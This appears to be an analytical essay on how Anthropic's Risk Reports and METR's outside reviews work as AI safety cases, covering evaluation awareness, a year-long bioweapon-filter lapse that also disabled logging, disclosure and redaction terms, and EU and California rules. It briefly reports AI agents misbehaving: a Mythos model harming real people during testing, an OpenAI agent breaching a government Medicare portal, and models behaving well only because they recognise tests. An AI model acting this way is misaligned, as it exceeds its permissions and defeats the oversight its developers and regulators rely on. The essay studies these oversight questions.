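METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It had run its own tests on Opus 4.6, and the model had been publicly available for months with no credible reports that it had automated an important field. Given only the evidence in the Risk Report, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion.

METR had used similar reasoning in March, when it reviewed a separate report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or its developer. METR agreed the risk was "very low but not negligible", but its confidence came partly from the model's weeks of public use without a major incident. It thought evaluation awareness might have weakened Anthropic's alignment tests, and it knew of some minor misbehaviour the tests had missed.

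The absence of bad news is better evidence that a widely used model can't do a research team's work than that no sabotage has occurred. Many customers would notice if the model could do that work, and some would say so publicly, but successful sabotage might go unnoticed for a long time.

In both cases, the evidence came too late to help anyone decide whether to release the model. A vehicle authority that worked this way would approve a car after it had been on the road for months, because nothing terrible had happened. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. METR's sabotage review followed five weeks later. Its review of the research argument started on 6 March and came out on 8 May, three months after the release.

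That might be acceptable if the same model stayed in use for ten years. But by the time METR finished, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to which neither the argument nor the review applied. Months of experience with Opus 4.6 provided little evidence about what Mythos Preview could do. A sound method would have been more useful than a correct guess about Opus 4.6, because it would have carried over to the new model.

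A regulator should therefore care about bad evidence even when the conclusion is true, because it has to judge the next model before anyone knows the answer, and a developer whose weak argument went unchallenged has an incentive to submit it again. As a result of METR's review, Anthropic was expected to correct the miscounted answer. METR also recommended offering respondents an answer below 1%, surveying more people in neutral language, and tracking inputs such as spending on research.

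### The filters that were off

The February report also described filters that stop Anthropic's models from helping people make biological weapons, but these filters were not running for some users. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* dates the lapse from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, to April 2026.

*国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故* (吕, 2026), a Chinese business news article, attributes the problem to a setting meant only for internal use, which had accidentally switched off the filters for about 50,000 outside contractors. The setting also stopped their conversations from being logged, so ordinary monitoring did not reveal the problem for almost a year. A later review found no evidence of misuse.

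This was an open-world failure in the safeguards. One setting disabled both the filters and the monitoring for these contractors, so the second layer added no protection, even though the two seem independent.

METR did not review the February report's sections on weapons, but even a careful reader would probably have missed the problem, because the description of the filters was accurate for most users. It would have been more useful to send a harmless request designed to trigger the filter, once from each type of account, and check that the system blocked and recorded it. Aviation and nuclear engineers routinely look for common causes of failure like this one, and any safety case that relies on several safeguards should address them too.

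The Risk Report process did ensure that the public found out about the lapse. Anthropic had committed to reporting departures from the safeguards it had described, and it disclosed this one in its second report, in August, about four months after the filters were turned back on.

### The August report

Anthropic published the second Risk Report, which runs to 186 pages and covers the company's models as of 15 July, on 14 August. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. 吕 describes one case in which Claude Mythos 5 carried out sustained, potentially harmful activity against real people and organisations while Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it with internet access and its safeguards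 removed.

The higher rating shows that incidents can change Anthropic's conclusions, as they should in a safety case. But the rating didn't trigger any action by itself, and Anthropic did not slow development broadly. Readers also can't tell how many more incidents would change "low" to "moderate". Anthropic had fixed the consequences of at least some findings in advance under the thresholds it later abandoned.

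The section on misalignment is much closer to a conventional safety case than the February argument about research. Anthropic built it from eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from known misbehaviour. The seventh is that "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that Anthropic has not overlooked an important way for its models to cause harm. This is the hardest claim to support, for the same reason that the unknown hazardous area in ISO 21448 is hard to measure, but critics can challenge it because Anthropic states it explicitly.

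The third claim is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects nearly everything it does and is unknown to Anthropic. Anthropic offers four reasons, each of which makes this only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they could support the stronger claim if they are independent, but experience with earlier models and the results of the current alignment assessment may not be independent of each other. If Anthropic judged the earlier models by similar assessments, models that behave well because they recognise a test would undermine both reasons.

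Anthropic also included Claude's review of the argument. The review may have found mistakes, but a model's review is weak independent evidence of whether similar models are trustworthy.

The evidence on automated research had improved. Anthropic tested its models on 449 real problems from its own research and engineering work, and estimated that a system able to replace its technical staff would solve at least 85%. 吕 gives the results:

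| Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Model 2, an unreleased internal model | 62.8% |

With 449 problems, each score has a margin of error of about 4.6 percentage points from chance alone, so the apparent drop from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 could be luck. The 22-point gap between Model 2 and the 85% mark is too large to be explained that way. This test provides much better evidence than asking 16 people whether something is unlikely. However, the 85% mark is still Anthropic's own estimate, and a test of full replacement does not address METR's point that partial automation could be dangerous.

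### Two versions of the same report

On partial automation, Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". A doubling in the pace of progress would have met its threshold. Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which METR read. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company's central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor".

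The public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate but left out the uncertainty, which readers most needed to know about because the threshold was two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". An outsider could have pointed this out only with access to both versions.

METR also made its own estimate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent over 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. That is roughly six person-months, compared with four for the review of DeepMind's case. The work included about 15 interviews and internal data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

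METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, as measured by an index that combines many benchmarks. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. So even people with extraordinary access could not settle whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold of two. An authority deciding whether to approve a model on that basis would need a rule for cases where the interval includes the limit, such as requiring the developer to show that the upper end is below it.

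### Who can see what, and who can publish

METR has worked under several different sets of terms:

| Review | Timing | What METR used | Anthropic's rights over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research section of the February report | Three months after Opus 4.6's release | The report, a private supplement and answers to questions | Could redact it or veto publication |
| Misalignment section of the August report | Nearly 10 weeks after the report | The internal version of the report only | Could redact it or veto publication |
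| Research section of the August report | 12 weeks after the report | The private report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Observations made almost seven weeks before release | Access to the model and some information from staff | Could review and edit the summary, which METR then approved |

The outside reviews began with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which appeared five months after the release of Claude Opus 4, one of the two models it covered. METR's pre-release work on Mythos 5.2 is the only review in the table that could have informed a release decision. METR did this work under an unpaid agreement and published the summary on the day the model came out.

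Anthropic did not veto any of these reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic made no redactions and that they made minor changes after its feedback but changed none of their conclusions during its review. An unused veto can still influence reviewers, who know that a harsh enough verdict might never be published. METR had said in the spring that it wanted to replace such vetoes with a right to redact.

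Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, describes a step in that direction. A METR team now has employee-like access and will publish its own risk assessments. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reports that six people from METR have company hardware, workspace and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

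OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements address the problem in the Cruise case, where the regulator knew only what the company chose to mention. An evaluator inside the company can come across evidence that nobody thought to include in a report. But the evaluator's access depends on a contract that the developer could presumably decline to renew. The examiners whom governments station in large banks have legal powers, and the banks can't dismiss them. METR also now examines both companies, so a mistake in its methods could affect both assessments.

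Redactions limit what the public can learn. Anthropic's policy lets it remove material from Risk Reports for reasons that include legal concerns and protecting intellectual property, public safety or privacy. Anthropic must disclose each redaction and tries to give a brief reason. In November, METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic justified its extensive redactions by saying the evidence might help other AI developers advance.

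Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a detailed account of what speeds up AI research might well speed up research elsewhere. But a government body with the right to read everything could check METR's argument without publishing those details.

### What the law requires

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring a safety case. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For its most capable models, a signatory must give the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable, what safety margins it has left and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate its justification. The code lists four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Companies must also look for other risks. They must use independent outside evaluators unless the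 model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires less argument and more disclosure. Large developers must follow their published frameworks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators were involved, though they don't have to involve any. They must regularly send the state summaries of risks from models they use internally, which matters for a model like Anthropic's Model 2. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

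Neither regime requires a developer to get permission before release, as type approval would. In the EU, the European Commission can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model after release, and since August 2026 it has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California can seek up to $1 million per violation. 吕 reports that Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was more than $11.5 billion, which is more than $1 million every 15 minutes.

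The AI Office can read a company's argument and find it inadequate, but the model may already be on the market by then. Before release, the company decides whether its argument is adequate. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy make that decision, and they can approve a risk assessment despite a critical review from METR.

### Incidents after release

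By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, as Fortune reported that month. Agents are models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Most of the cases dated from May or June, so the public often learned of them months later.

Waymo's crashes can be divided by miles driven to give a rate, but this list comes with no comparable figure, such as the number of tasks the agents did. Nineteen cases could be alarming or reassuring, depending on whether the agents had done a thousand tasks or a billion. There is also no human benchmark, and the cases are of such different kinds that their total means little. The total also depends on how thoroughly a company looks for cases, so a developer with poor monitoring could publish a shorter list than a careful one. Anthropic's missing logs would have kept any misuse by its contractors out of such a count.

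The individual cases are more useful than the total because each one can be a defeater for a claim in a safety case, such as the claim that an agent stays within the systems it has permission to use. In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for Medicare data. Information Age reported in November that the government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor, so a legal duty to report might not have covered the breach.

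California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Its definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophes that have begun to happen, and models that deceive their developers in ways that make a catastrophe materially more likely. The EU's code sets reporting deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Under either regime, a developer whose weapons filters failed without any known misuse would probably not have to file an incident report. The failure would undermine a claim in the developer's safety justification, so the EU's code might require the developer to update that justification for the AI Office, but the public might not see the update.

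American crash-reporting rules had the same gap. They did not require Waymo to report that its cars had passed stopped school buses, because the cars hit no one. Regulators could require frontier AI developers to report any period when a safeguard in their safety case was not working, even if no one exploited the failure. They could also require developers to report how many tasks their agents completed, broken down by the kind of system the agents had access to, so that outsiders could calculate rates per task.
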